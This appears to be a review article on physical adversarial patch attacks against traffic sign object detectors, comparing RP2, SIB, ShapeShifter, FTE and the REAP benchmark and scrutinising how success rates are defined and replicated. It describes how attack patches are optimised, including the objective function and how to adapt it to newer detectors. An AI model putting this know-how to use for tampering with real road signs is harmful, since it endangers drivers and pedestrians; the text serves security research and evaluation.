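# Replications of traffic sign patch attacks on newer object detectors

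## What a sign patch attack is, and what it means to reproduce one

A sign patch attack uses a printed pattern, stuck on a traffic sign or covering it, that has been computed to make a vision model misread or miss the sign. People can usually see the pattern and still read the sign. The model is a deep neural network, a program that has learned from labelled photographs to turn pixels into labels, and small, deliberately chosen changes to its input can make its output wrong. Traffic signs suit research on this weakness because they are flat, cheap to print and easy to put beside a road. A car also reads them by camera alone, so no second sensor such as lidar can correct the mistake, as *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) points out.

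*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reported that two printed stickers on a stop sign hid it from a widely used detector in 85.0% of video frames in a laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. The method is called RP2. Later studies have mostly tried to reproduce RP2 and two successors, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), on newer detectors, often with much lower success rates. The detectors may have become more robust, the patches may be outdated, or the first tests may have favored the attacker.

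### Classifiers and detectors

A sign classifier takes an image already cropped to the sign and returns one label, while an object detector takes the whole street scene and returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that this difference matters a great deal for attacks. Until then, researchers had attacked sign classifiers that worked on crops of 32 by 32 pixels. A tight crop, resized to a fixed format, removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle, so the pattern only has to work on something close to one standard view. A detector's boxes are never that exact, so the pattern has to work even when the sign sits a little to the left in one box and fills too much of the next. In some detectors, pixels outside the box (the pole,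 the road) also influence the label.

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is the best-known family of one-stage detectors, which predict all boxes and labels in a single pass of one network. YOLOv2, the version that Eykholt and colleagues attacked, divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and makes five box predictions per cell, or 1,805 per image. Each prediction has a position, a box confidence (the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The program multiplies the box confidence by the highest class probability and discards the box if the product is too low. Non-max suppression then deletes redundant boxes that overlap heavily. YOLOv3 makes predictions at three scales, for large, medium and small objects, and can detect a sign at any one of them, so a patch has to work at all three to hide the sign.

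Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, use one network to propose regions that may contain an object and a second step to assign a class to each region. They have generally been slower than YOLO and more accurate. Lu and colleagues found that, as a stop sign shrank in the image, YOLO stopped detecting it well before Faster R-CNN did. This also happened with unaltered signs, so counting every missed sign as a success can overstate an attack's effect.

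Transformer detectors predict objects through attention layers, which update each part of the image representation with information from all the other parts. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first such detector, DETR. A conventional network reduces the photograph to a coarse grid of features, and attention layers relate the grid positions to one another. A fixed number of learned vectors, called object queries, then take information from this grid, and each query produces one prediction, either a class with a box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one query, which discourages duplicate predictions, so DETR needs no non-max suppression. It did better than Faster R-CNN on large objects but worse on small ones, which is a drawback for detecting distant signs.

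Later models vary this design. *A Survey of Visual Transformers* (2021) describes YOLOS, which despite its name is a DETR-like model with only the encoder half, and DINO, which adds training on deliberately disturbed boxes. In *Beyond Hungarian*, Qiu, Li and Long (2026) replaced the pairing step. It is hard to tell from the architecture alone how patches would affect these models. Attention over the whole image could help a detector recognise a damaged sign from its surroundings, but it could equally give a patch more ways to interfere.

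### Computing a patch

The attacker needs a picture of the sign, a mask that marks where the pattern may go (two horizontal bars, for instance) and a detector to compute against. A program pastes the current pattern onto the sign, places the sign at a random position and angle in a scene, runs the detector and records the score for "stop sign". It calculates how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would alter that score, and shifts the pixels in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many simulated views so that the final pattern works on average across them, a method called expectation over transformation. When Eykholt and colleagues left out the random positions, their patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the image.

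Their objective, slightly simplified in notation, was

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\, TV(M\delta) \;+\; NPS(M\delta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\,J_d\big(x_i + T_i(M\delta)\big)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $M$ is the mask, $x_i$ is a scene containing the sign, and $T_i$ is the shift and rotation that fit the pattern to the sign in that scene. The term $TV$ (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it small gives smooth patterns, which a camera can still resolve from further away. $NPS$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. $J_d$ is the term that suppresses detection, and it equals the highest stop-sign probability in any box of any grid cell. Using the maximum makes sense because a single box with a high probability is enough for a detection.

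Other papers have varied the method. *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB; Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) also pushed the network's intermediate features away from those of a clean sign, and pasted its signs into street backgrounds found through web searches. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) trained patterns, some of them for clothing, to lower the detector's score for the presence of any object. None of these methods is tied to one detector, so anyone with access to a newer model can adapt the last term of the objective to that model's output and run the program again.

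The attacks above that stop the detector from reporting a real sign are called hiding attacks. An appearing attack, such as a poster on a wall, makes the detector report a sign that is not there. Both terms come from Zhao and colleagues; Eykholt and colleagues used "disappearance" and "creation". Replications have mostly studied hiding attacks.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model under test, including its weights, and computes the patch on it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the patch on one model, called the surrogate, and tests it on another. Carmakers do not publish their sign recognition models, so *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) treats transfer as the realistic case for commercial vehicles.

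### Thresholds, misses and success rates

Whether a patch hides a sign depends partly on the confidence threshold, the score below which a box does not count as a detection. If a patch lowers the stop-sign score from 0.9 to 0.3, the attack succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.1. Eykholt and colleagues used 0.1 for YOLOv2 instead of the default 0.25, which made the test harder for their patch. The Faster R-CNN program on which they tested transfer has a default of 0.8. Because scores from two detectors are not on a common scale, there is no simple correction for differences in threshold, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between detectors' results.

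The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real signs for which the detector returns no correct box. On unmodified signs, this is the baseline miss rate. A box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps the sign's true box enough. Overlap is usually measured as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5.

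Mean average precision (mAP) does not depend on a single confidence threshold. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number per class, and mAP is the mean over classes, often over several overlap requirements as well. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) report mAP beside the FNR for this reason in *REAP*, a benchmark built from street photographs. However, mAP also falls with false alarms and badly placed boxes, so a ten-point drop does not show how many signs were hidden.

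Most attack papers give the attack success rate (ASR) as their main result, but they define it in two ways. Eykholt et al. divide the number of frames in which the detector misses the patched sign by the total number of frames, and Zhao et al. also divide by all frames in the video. Hingun et al. consider only the signs that the detector finds without a patch, and calculate the share of those that it misses once the patch is on.

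An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A video has 100 frames. The detector misses the plain sign in 40 of them, perhaps because the car is still far away, and misses the patched sign in 55, the original 40 among them. By the first definition the ASR is 55%. By the second, only 60 frames had a detection to remove, the patch removed 15, and the ASR is 15/60 = 25%. If the baseline miss rate is $b$, the miss rate with the patch is $m$, and the patch never helps the detector, then

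$$ASR_{\text{second}} = \frac{m-b}{1-b}$$

The two definitions agree when $b$ is zero. When $b$ is 40%, a patch that has no effect scores 40% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

Some papers report how often the detector misses the unmodified sign, so readers can check whether the choice of definition affects the result. In *NaturalAE* (2020), another stop-sign attack, the detectors found the unmodified sign in all 45 indoor and all 45 outdoor photographs, so the choice makes no difference there.

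Applying the formula above makes a large difference to the results of Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, who filmed a roadside stop sign from 45 metres down to 4 and reported detection rates for nine distance ranges. Their reproduced RP2 patch has an overall ASR of 71.2% on YOLOv2, which is the plain average of the miss rates over the nine ranges. The same average for the unmodified sign is 66.4%, because YOLOv2 found neither sign beyond 25 metres and almost never found either beyond 20. The formula turns these two figures into an ASR of about 14%. This is only an estimate, because between 10 and 20 metres YOLOv2 found the patched sign slightly more often than the plain one. These figures don't carry over directly to the 2018 result, because Eykholt and colleagues started filming at 30 feet (about 9 metres), and within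 10 metres YOLOv2 found the plain sign in every frame of the 2023 test.

The second definition requires the same view with and without the patch. This is easy to get when a program draws the patch into an existing photograph, but two drives past a real sign never produce identical frames, so outdoor studies can at best compare miss rates at similar distances.

### Replay, re-optimisation and transfer

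"Reproducing" an attack can mean three different experiments, and they support different conclusions.

A replay shows an already published pattern to another detector without recomputing it. In 2017, Lu and colleagues did this with stop signs that another group had designed against classifiers, and YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected them about as well as ordinary stop signs. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that works on a detector, and they left open whether one could exist. Within a year, the group that had made the signs adapted its method to detectors, computed new stickers against YOLOv2 and reported the 2018 figures. A failed replay shows only that an old pattern does not work on the detector tested, and the attacker could still compute a new one. A successful replay is more informative, because it means that the newer detector shares the old weakness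 and the attacker can reuse the existing pattern.

Re-optimisation means running the published method again on the newer detector. If the method still works on the old detector but fails on the new one, that is decent evidence that the new one is harder to attack, at least by this method, though a better-tuned attack might still succeed. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the second team has reproduced the method. RP2, SIB and FTE had no publicly released code when Wang and colleagues began their 2024 study, so the team rebuilt all three attacks from the papers, with advice from the original authors, and first checked them in the original set-ups. RP2 reached 60.5% against a published 63.5%, and FTE reached 98.7% against 98.8%. SIB reached 84.5% against a published 60.5%, a gap of 24 points with the same type of detector and the same distances. Wang and colleagues attribute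 such gaps mostly to optimisation settings and to the photographs used to compute the patch, so a difference of that size between an original and a replication may have nothing to do with the detector.

A transfer test computes a patch on a surrogate and tries it on a model that the attacker cannot inspect. Success shows that the attack requires no inside knowledge of the target. Failure may mean that the target is robust, or only that the surrogate is too unlike it, in which case a white-box attack on the same target might work well. A replay on a new detector is technically a transfer too, since the old pattern came from an old model, but in a transfer test the attacker can compute a fresh patch using one or more current surrogates.

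### Four sources of difference

Four things can change between an early paper and its replication, and most replications change more than one at once, so a lower success rate alone is not enough to tell which change caused it.

- The detector changes, and its name is only a rough guide to how much. In their 2023 study, Wang and colleagues printed stop-sign images that the authors of SIB had supplied and tested them on Faster R-CNN, a model type that SIB had attacked successfully. The overall ASR was 5.2%. They suspected that their copy of Faster R-CNN, which came from a different software package, had different trained weights.
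- The patch changes, in its pattern and also in its size. Hingun and colleagues note that the RP2 and SIB patches were close to the largest they tested themselves, two rectangles of 10 by 20 inches, and that a single square of 10 by 10 inches did far less.
- The test scene changes. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers went from 85.0% in the laboratory to 63.5% outdoors with the detector and the pattern unchanged. Earlier teams often moved the camera straight towards the sign, whereas a car passes a sign at the side of the road. Light, distance and the number of different signs vary as well, and a few hundred frames from one short video are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate signs.
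- The measure of success changes. The confidence threshold and the definition of ASR both move the result, and so does the choice between single frames and system-level success, which requires that the attack change what the car displays or does. Some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it (spatial memorisation), and against such a car a hiding attack that works in most frames can still fail completely.

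## 2017–2022: the success rates that later studies tried to reproduce

In 2017, Lu and colleagues made the first attempt to use adversarial stop signs against detectors. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on videos of signs that another group had built to fool classifiers, and both detectors still detected the signs. YOLO did even better when that group sent its videos in full resolution. Lu and colleagues published no frame counts because they thought the effect was too strong to need statistics, so there is no success rate to compare with later ones. They thought a pattern was more likely to fool a detector occasionally, under the right circumstances, than across many distances and angles.

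By the end of 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, who had made those signs, had stickers that worked much better. Their *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) showed a short video in which YOLOv2 detected the stickered stop sign only when the camera was close to it. The note gave neither the algorithm nor any counts, but both appeared in 2018.

### The reported success rates

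Eykholt and colleagues tested two versions of RP2: a poster that covers the whole sign, and two rectangular stickers at its top and bottom. They computed both on YOLOv2 and then ran the videos through Faster R-CNN as well. The table gives the number of frames, out of the total, in which the detector found no stop sign.

| RP2 version and place | YOLOv2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
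| Poster, indoors | 202/236 (85.6%) | 189/220 (85.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156/215 (72.5%) | 84/209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210/247 (85.0%) | 146/248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146/230 (63.5%) | 47/249 (18.9%) |

Each video lasted only several seconds. Eykholt and colleagues say they tested both detectors on the same videos, yet the frame totals for the two detectors differ by up to 19.

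Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN directly. This detector can propose several overlapping regions for one sign, so their program pushes the label towards a wrong class in all of them at once. It changes only the red part of the sign. Two patterns target a particular wrong label ("person" or "sports ball"), and a third targets any wrong label. In 15 indoor photographs, the strong versions kept the detector from reporting a stop sign in 14, 14 and 11 cases respectively. Weaker, less conspicuous versions did so in 2, 8 and 8.

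Chen and colleagues then placed each strong version beside a real stop sign in a parking lot and drove towards the pair. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame of all three videos. It recognised the altered sign in 1 of 405 frames for the "person" pattern, and in none of the 445 and 367 frames for the other two. These are the highest success rates of the period for hiding attacks, and the results for the real sign show that the detector could find stop signs in that scene.

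Zhao and colleagues' SIB patches cover much less of the sign. They succeeded against YOLOv3 in 92.4% of frames indoors and 53% outdoors, and against Faster R-CNN in 75.1% indoors and 67% outdoors. From a car at 30 km/h, the success rate was 72% on a straight road and 60% during a left turn at a crossroads. Zhao and colleagues used street photographs as backgrounds when computing the patch. With random backgrounds instead, the outdoor rate on YOLOv3 was 31% rather than 53%.

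Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, moved to YOLOv5 and to a different sign, a 40 km/h speed limit, because the car they wanted to test reads only speed limits. Their method, FTE, blurs the simulated views and lowers their resolution to imitate a camera in a moving car. It then lowers the object scores of the ten most confident boxes that overlap the sign. On a sunny day, from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h, the hiding attack succeeded in 96.48% of 824 frames. The success rate varied more in tests at separate distances and angles, falling to 50% in some positions on a cloudy day and below 70% in some at night, when the sign reflected light.

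### What the test conditions did to the scores

The four papers differ in almost every condition that affects a success rate. In the table, COCO is a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 labelled object classes, and TT100K is a dataset of Chinese street images with labelled signs.

| | RP2, Eykholt and colleagues | ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues | SIB, Zhao and colleagues | FTE, Jia and colleagues |
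|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector attacked | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 |
| Training data | COCO | COCO | COCO | TT100K, 50 sign classes |
| Patch size | Whole sign, or 20–25% of it | Whole red area | 20–25% of the sign | Whole sign, reprinted |
| Distance | From 30 ft (9 m) | Photos at 5–40 ft (1.5–12 m); video from about 200 ft (61 m) | 1–25 m | 0–30 m |
| Camera path | Approach until the sign left the picture | 15 fixed positions; drive at 5–15 mph | Approach at four angles up to 60°; drives at 6 and 30 km/h | Approach at angles up to 60° either side; drive at 20–30 km/h |
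| Frames | 215–247 per video | 15 photos; 367–445 per drive | About 900 per video on average | Over 200 per distance and angle; 824 in the drive |
| Success | No stop-sign box, out of all frames | "Stop sign" is not the highest-scoring label | Detector fooled, out of all frames | Plain sign found and altered sign missed, out of all frames |
| Code released | Only for the older classifier attack | Yes | No | No |

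A car at 30 km/h covers the 9 metres of RP2's videos in about a second. Zhao and colleagues argue that a car that first recognises a stop sign at 10 metres may be unable to stop in time, so most of the RP2 test took place at distances where detection would have come too late anyway. At short range the camera can resolve the pattern well, which helps the attacker, but the detector also rarely misses a plain sign, so few of the recorded misses would have happened without the attack.

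SIB did better at long range, with an average of 89% at 20 to 25 metres against 70% at 10 to 15 metres. YOLOv3's tendency to miss distant signs explains very little of this result, at least with the camera Zhao and colleagues used. When they tested an unmodified sign, YOLOv3 missed it in about 15% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, averaged over the four angles. Correcting for these misses with the formula from the previous section lowers the 89% only to about 87%.

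ShapeShifter's indoor success rates depend heavily on close views. Eight of the 15 photographs were taken at 10 feet or less, and only three were taken beyond 20 feet. A single photograph changes the rate by almost seven percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues kept the camera facing the sign throughout their recordings, and in the driving test a passenger filmed towards it. In footage from a camera fixed to a car, the sign would drift to the edge of the picture and then leave it. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that YOLOv2 detected the sign very often once the stickers began to leave the picture. This did not happen with the poster because some of its pattern was always visible. Part of the gap between poster and stickers outdoors may therefore come from the last frames of the approach.

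With the sign on a pole, SIB's success rate on YOLOv3 was almost 40 points lower outdoors than indoors. Removing the pole outdoors raised the rate from 53% to 76.6% on YOLOv3 and from 67% to 81% on Faster R-CNN. Both detectors apparently use the pole and the street as evidence for a stop sign, so a loose sign in a laboratory is easier to attack than one at the roadside. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the pole in all their other experiments, which makes their outdoor figures a fairer standard for replications than the 92.4%.

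In a digital test with 10,000 random views per patch, SIB's success rate reached 90% when the patch covered about 20% of the sign and levelled off at around 97% near 25%. Zhao and colleagues chose patches covering 20% to 25% of the sign as a compromise between success and visibility. Color also affected the success rate, which was only about 30% outdoors for a reddish version meant to blend in with the sign.

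ShapeShifter's success rate depends on how success is defined. The detector failed to recognise the "person" sign as a stop sign in 404 of 405 frames, but labelled it a person in only 190 of them, or 47%. A later author who quotes 47% as the success rate is describing a harder task than hiding the sign. Confidence thresholds also differ between studies. For ShapeShifter, Chen and colleagues lowered theirs from the default 0.5 to 0.3, while Jia and colleagues used 0.25 on YOLOv5.

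### Transfer to other detectors

Later papers summarise transfer as 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE. The figures agree with the original data, but they do not show that newer attacks transfer better.

RP2's 18.9% is for stickers outdoors and is the lowest of the four transfer results in the first table. The Faster R-CNN program's high default threshold probably raised all four results.

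SIB's 46.1% is the mean of eight outdoor success rates, which range from 9% to 78% and depend heavily on the surrogate, the detector used to compute the patch. Patches computed on YOLOv3 hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 10% of frames, from SSD (another one-stage detector) in 46%, and from the two-stage detectors R-FCN and Mask R-CNN in 19.2% and 9%, a mean of 21%. Patches computed on Faster R-CNN reached 76.8% on YOLOv3 and 78%, 72% and 58% on the other three, a mean of 71%. Because SSD could not detect a plain stop sign beyond 15 metres, Zhao and colleagues tested it only on the part of the video filmed from about 12.5 metres or closer.

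The 89.8% for FTE is the mean of 95.02% on Faster R-CNN, 95.40% on SSD, 71.02% on RetinaNet and 97.64% on CenterNet (the last two are also one-stage detectors). The test used a whole reprinted sign, viewed from straight ahead, and Jia and colleagues had trained all four targets on the same TT100K images as YOLOv5. Some of the successes may be ordinary misses, in which the detector would have missed the plain sign too. If a frame counted only when the detector found the plain sign, CenterNet must have found it in at least 97.64% of frames between 0 and 30 metres, but Jia and colleagues describe CenterNet as inaccurate on small, distant signs.

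ShapeShifter's results show that shared training data is not enough for transfer. Chen and colleagues tested other COCO-trained detectors on their 15 indoor views and concluded that the patterns mostly fail to transfer. Seven of these detectors together failed to recognize the "person" sign as a stop sign in 45 of 105 cases (43%), the "sports ball" sign in 30 and the untargeted sign in 3. Misses for the "person" sign ranged from 14 of 15 views on one version of Faster R-CNN to none on another. A version of SSD missed it in 13 of 15 views but detected the untargeted sign in all 15, so a general inability to detect stop signs does not explain those misses. Zhao and colleagues later listed ShapeShifter as unable to transfer, which is too harsh for the "person" pattern. A replication that tests one pattern on one new detector could find almost any success rate in this range.

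### Limits that the authors stated

Eykholt and colleagues presented their attack as a proof of concept in relatively controlled settings. The attack failed when poor light, long distances or sharp angles blurred the pattern until only the sign's shape, color and lettering remained. They tested the detector in isolation and left open whether the attack could compromise a car's full control pipeline. YOLOv2 still found the sign in some frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real system to act on the majority of its predictions, which would favor their attack, but they did not test this.

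Chen and colleagues conceded that people would probably notice their signs. They attributed the failures at a viewing angle of 60° to their simulation, which had left out the distortion such an angle causes. They also doubted that a safety-critical system would use an off-the-shelf detector that looks for sports balls. Zhao and colleagues described their transfer tests as preliminary and reported that direct light on the patch reduced its effect.

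Of the four teams, only Jia and colleagues tried their signs on a production car, a 2021 model that displays the speed limit after passing a sign. The car did not display the 40 km/h limit after it passed the altered sign. The team reported this result for one car and gave no success rate. They did not know what kind of network the car used, and they called this lack of access the biggest obstacle to such attacks.

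## 2022–2023: the REAP benchmark on 14,651 real signs

The early success rates came from a few signs, each filmed for a few hundred frames, and every team chose its own distances, camera path and light. Repeating such tests on thousands of signs would take far too long, so Hingun and colleagues drew patches digitally into photographs of 14,651 real traffic signs. They named the benchmark REAP, for "realistic adversarial patch". A first version appeared at a workshop in 2022, and a larger one at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in 2023.

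### How REAP puts a patch on a sign

The photographs come from Mapillary Vistas, a set of 20,000 street-level images from around the world. Its annotations mark the pixels of each traffic sign but give all signs the same label. Hingun and colleagues trained a classifier on another Mapillary dataset, MTSD, which distinguishes over 300 kinds of sign, and used it to label the signs in Vistas. The classifier was about 98% accurate on MTSD's validation images. The team inspected by hand any label that automatic checks could not confirm.

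A program then works out the camera's angle to each sign. It takes the convex hull of the marked pixels, the tightest shape around them that has no dents, which repairs places where an annotator slipped or a branch covers the edge. It fits an ellipse to this shape, or a polygon if the ellipse fits badly. The keypoints are the sign's four corners or, if it is round, the four ends of the ellipse's axes. Matching them to the same points on a flat drawing of the sign gives a perspective transform, which maps a square patch on the drawing to the skewed shape it would have in the photograph. Triangles have only three corners, so for them the program uses a simpler affine transform, which keeps parallel lines parallel. The team checked all annotations and corrected the errors.

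The patch also has to match the light. A pattern pasted in at full brightness would stand out on a sign photographed at dusk, so the program changes its contrast and brightness:

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta, \qquad \beta = q_{20}, \qquad \alpha = q_{80} - q_{20}$$

Here $P$ holds the patch's pixel values, from 0 to 1, and $q_{20}$ and $q_{80}$ are the 20th and 80th percentiles of the real sign's pixel values, pooled over the three colour channels. Suppose a sign in the shade has $q_{20} = 0.15$ and $q_{80} = 0.45$. White in the patch becomes 0.45, black becomes 0.15, and the pattern keeps 30% of its contrast. The method assumes that every sign contains both very dark and very bright areas. On a sign without bright areas, it would darken the patch too much and understate the attack's effect.

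Both steps are differentiable, which means a program can trace how each patch pixel affects their output. The attacker can therefore compute the patch directly for realistic views and lighting.

To see how closely the rendering matches a real print, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs with and without a patch in four scenes with different lighting, which gave 44 pairs of photographs. They drew the patch into each photograph of the bare sign and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch. The perspective transform placed the corners most accurately, with a root mean square error of 1.13, against 1.35 for an affine transform and 1.72 for shifting and scaling alone. For lighting, the percentile method had an error of 0.110 on a 0-to-1 scale, slightly below the 0.113 and 0.117 of the best versions of two alternative methods. They compared corner positions and pixel values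 but did not check whether a detector gives the same output for the photographed and rendered patches. The geometric and lighting transforms also leave out printing errors and motion blur, which would probably weaken a real patch further.

The benchmark has two forms. REAP uses the 100 most common sign classes of MTSD. REAP-S groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size, such as octagon, circle, small diamond and large diamond. The 2022 version of the paper contained only REAP-S, under the name REAP, so a citation of "REAP" from before August 2023 refers to the 11-class form.

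REAP-S assumes a physical size for each sign class so that patch sizes can be given in inches. It treats octagons as 36 inches wide, but real stop signs can also measure 24 or 48 inches, and the photographs do not show which size is present. A "10-inch" patch in this benchmark is therefore a fixed share of the sign, and a real 10-inch sticker would cover more than twice that share of a 24-inch stop sign.

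### Detectors and attacks

Hingun and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, the transformer detector DINO, and YOLOF, a one-stage detector from 2021 that predicts from a single level of image features. They trained all three on MTSD without the random image alterations that usually make a detector more robust.

The team rebuilt two published attacks, RP2 and DPatch, from their papers and optimised new patches with white-box access to the detectors. RP2 pushes the detector towards any wrong label for the sign. DPatch increases the detector's whole training loss, which also covers the position of the box and, in detectors that have one, the score for containing an object. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or gives it the wrong class. The attack success rate (ASR) excludes signs that the detector misses even without a patch.

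The attacker computes one patch per sign class, using 5 photographs on REAP and 50 on REAP-S, and the benchmark tests the patch on other photographs. The same patch has to work on every stop sign in the collection, at any distance and in any light. Eykholt and colleagues also computed their stickers over many simulated views, but they only had to hide the sign they filmed. Hingun and colleagues consider a patch for a whole class the more alarming threat, because an attacker could distribute one design for millions of signs.

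### Results on the two versions

The table shows the false negative rate on REAP in percent, with mAP in brackets. All patches in the main results come from DPatch.

| Patch (inches) | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 (72.9) | 18.5 (54.8) | 14.1 (68.2) |
| 10 × 10 | 15.4 (59.4) | 33.7 (43.5) | 32.0 (60.4) |
| 10 × 20 | 22.4 (46.5) | 42.7 (36.6) | 35.4 (52.6) |
| Two of 10 × 20 | 50.0 (18.2) | 72.8 (19.4) | 62.8 (39.5) |

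The smallest patch raised the miss rate by 11 to 18 percentage points. The paper gives no ASR for REAP, but applying the formula from the first section to these figures gives rough estimates of 12% for Faster R-CNN, 19% for YOLOF and 21% for DINO. With two large rectangles, the estimates are 48%, 67% and 57%. On REAP-S, where the paper reports both measures for the same detectors, the formula's estimates are within about one point of the measured ASR. Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks do not succeed on a majority of images. That is true of the single patches, but two large rectangles defeated YOLOF and DINO on most signs.

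The attacks did better on REAP-S. The next table compares their ASR there with their ASR on synthetic signs, which the team made by pasting one standard drawing of each sign into street photographs at random positions and angles.

| Patch (inches) | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | Synthetic | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| 10 × 10 | REAP-S | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
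| 10 × 20 | Synthetic | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| 10 × 20 | REAP-S | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | Synthetic | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | REAP-S | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

The team had expected REAP-S to be easier for the defender, since telling 11 shapes apart is simpler than distinguishing 100 signs. But the attacker had ten times as many photographs to compute from. Some REAP-S classes also differ only in size, so a patch succeeds if it makes the detector report a small diamond as a large one, an error that would matter little to a driver. On Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch succeeded on 89.1% of small diamonds and 6.1% of large ones. Part of that difference is because the patch covers more of a small sign, but confusion of sizes probably contributes.

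Two figures in the paper's text contradict its REAP-S table. Hingun and colleagues write that a small patch raises the false negative rate on REAP-S by 8 to 12 points, but the table shows increases of 30.3, 31.5 and 23.4 points for the three detectors. They also conclude that a clearly visible patch fools an undefended model on less than 28% of signs, but the lowest attack success rate in the table is 28.0%. Both mismatches appear in the preprint and the ICCV version, and the tables are more reliable than the text.

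Part of the discrepancy may be left over from the 2022 version, in which the team weighted each class by its number of signs and concluded that visible patches fool a model on less than 25% of signs. Over half of the benchmark's signs are circles, on which small patches do fairly badly. Applying the same weights to the 2023 per-class results gives small patches an ASR of roughly 32% for Faster R-CNN, 30% for YOLOF and 26% for DINO. A small patch therefore works on somewhat under a third of the signs a car would meet in these photographs, which is lower than the table suggests but still mostly above the 28% in the text.

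These results do not settle whether a transformer detector is harder to attack. With the smallest patch, DINO had the lowest ASR on REAP-S but the largest rise in missed signs on REAP. Yet its mAP on REAP fell by only 7.8 points, compared with 13.5 for Faster R-CNN and 11.3 for YOLOF. This is likely because DINO often still placed a correct box on the sign but gave it a score below the chosen threshold, so the ranking depends partly on that threshold. DINO also used a different backbone (the part of the network that extracts image features), pre-trained on a larger collection of images, so any advantage cannot be attributed to its attention layers.

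### Synthetic signs and real ones

With the smallest patch, the synthetic test overstated the attack success rate by 29 to 50 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues set the confidence threshold for the synthetic signs so that detectors missed unpatched signs at about the same rate in both tests, so baseline miss rates do not explain the gap.

The gap between synthetic and real results is extreme for stop signs. A small patch made Faster R-CNN miss or misclassify 97.5% of synthetic octagons but 27.7% of real ones. For YOLOF, the figures were 86.5% and 18.6%. The synthetic results also don't reliably rank the sign classes by vulnerability. Faster R-CNN failed on nearly all synthetic circles and small diamonds, but on real signs the patch worked on 26.2% of circles and 89.1% of small diamonds. Researchers therefore can't estimate the success rate on real signs by applying a fixed discount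 to the synthetic rate.

Lighting accounts for much of the gap between synthetic and real signs. When the team left out the relighting step, the ASR of the smallest patch rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, a little under half of the gap for each detector. Most real signs in the photographs have less contrast than a drawing on a screen, and relighting reduces the patch's contrast by the same amount. Geometry mattered less. Replacing the perspective transform with shifting and scaling lowered mAP under attack by 3.3 points on Faster R-CNN and 1.4 on YOLOF. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the real signs' wear, distance and partial cover, since the synthetic test repeats one clean drawing.

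The choice of percentiles also affects the result. YOLOF's mAP under attack is 47.4 with the 20th and 80th percentiles. It falls to 41.7 with the 5th and 95th, which leave the patch more contrast, and rises to 50.4 with the 30th and 70th. The team chose the 20th and 80th because the 20th percentile gave the smallest error against the 44 real photographs, so the strength of the attack in this benchmark depends partly on that small set.

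This comparison weakens the early digital results more than the filmed ones. SIB's success rates were far higher in its digital test than outdoors, which fits the pattern in REAP-S. The synthetic test in REAP-S imitates how Eykholt and colleagues computed their RP2 stickers, but they measured success by filming printed stickers under real light. If the filmed RP2 rates were too high, the cause must be something else, such as the short distances, the single sign or the size of the stickers.

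### Patch size

Hingun and colleagues attribute the high early success rates mainly to patch size. Their two large rectangles, which they compare to the RP2 and SIB patches, still reach 82% to 86% on REAP-S. On this explanation, the old attacks are about as effective against three newly trained detectors as originally reported, and only smaller stickers are weak.

The patches match only loosely in size. Two such rectangles cover 37% of a 36-inch octagon (about 1,074 square inches), one covers 19% and the smallest patch covers 9%. The RP2 and SIB patches covered 20% to 25% of the sign, which is closer to a single rectangle, for which the ASR on REAP-S is 38% to 56%. However, RP2 resembles the two-rectangle version in layout, with one sticker at the top and one at the bottom.

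Averaging over all classes makes the comparison even harder, because the same patch covers more of a small sign. In REAP-S, two rectangles cover 58% of a circle and 72% of a square, and covering that much of a sign with plain paper might also confuse a detector. Neither results table includes a same-size plain patch as a control, so it is unclear how much of the high ASR comes from the computed pattern.

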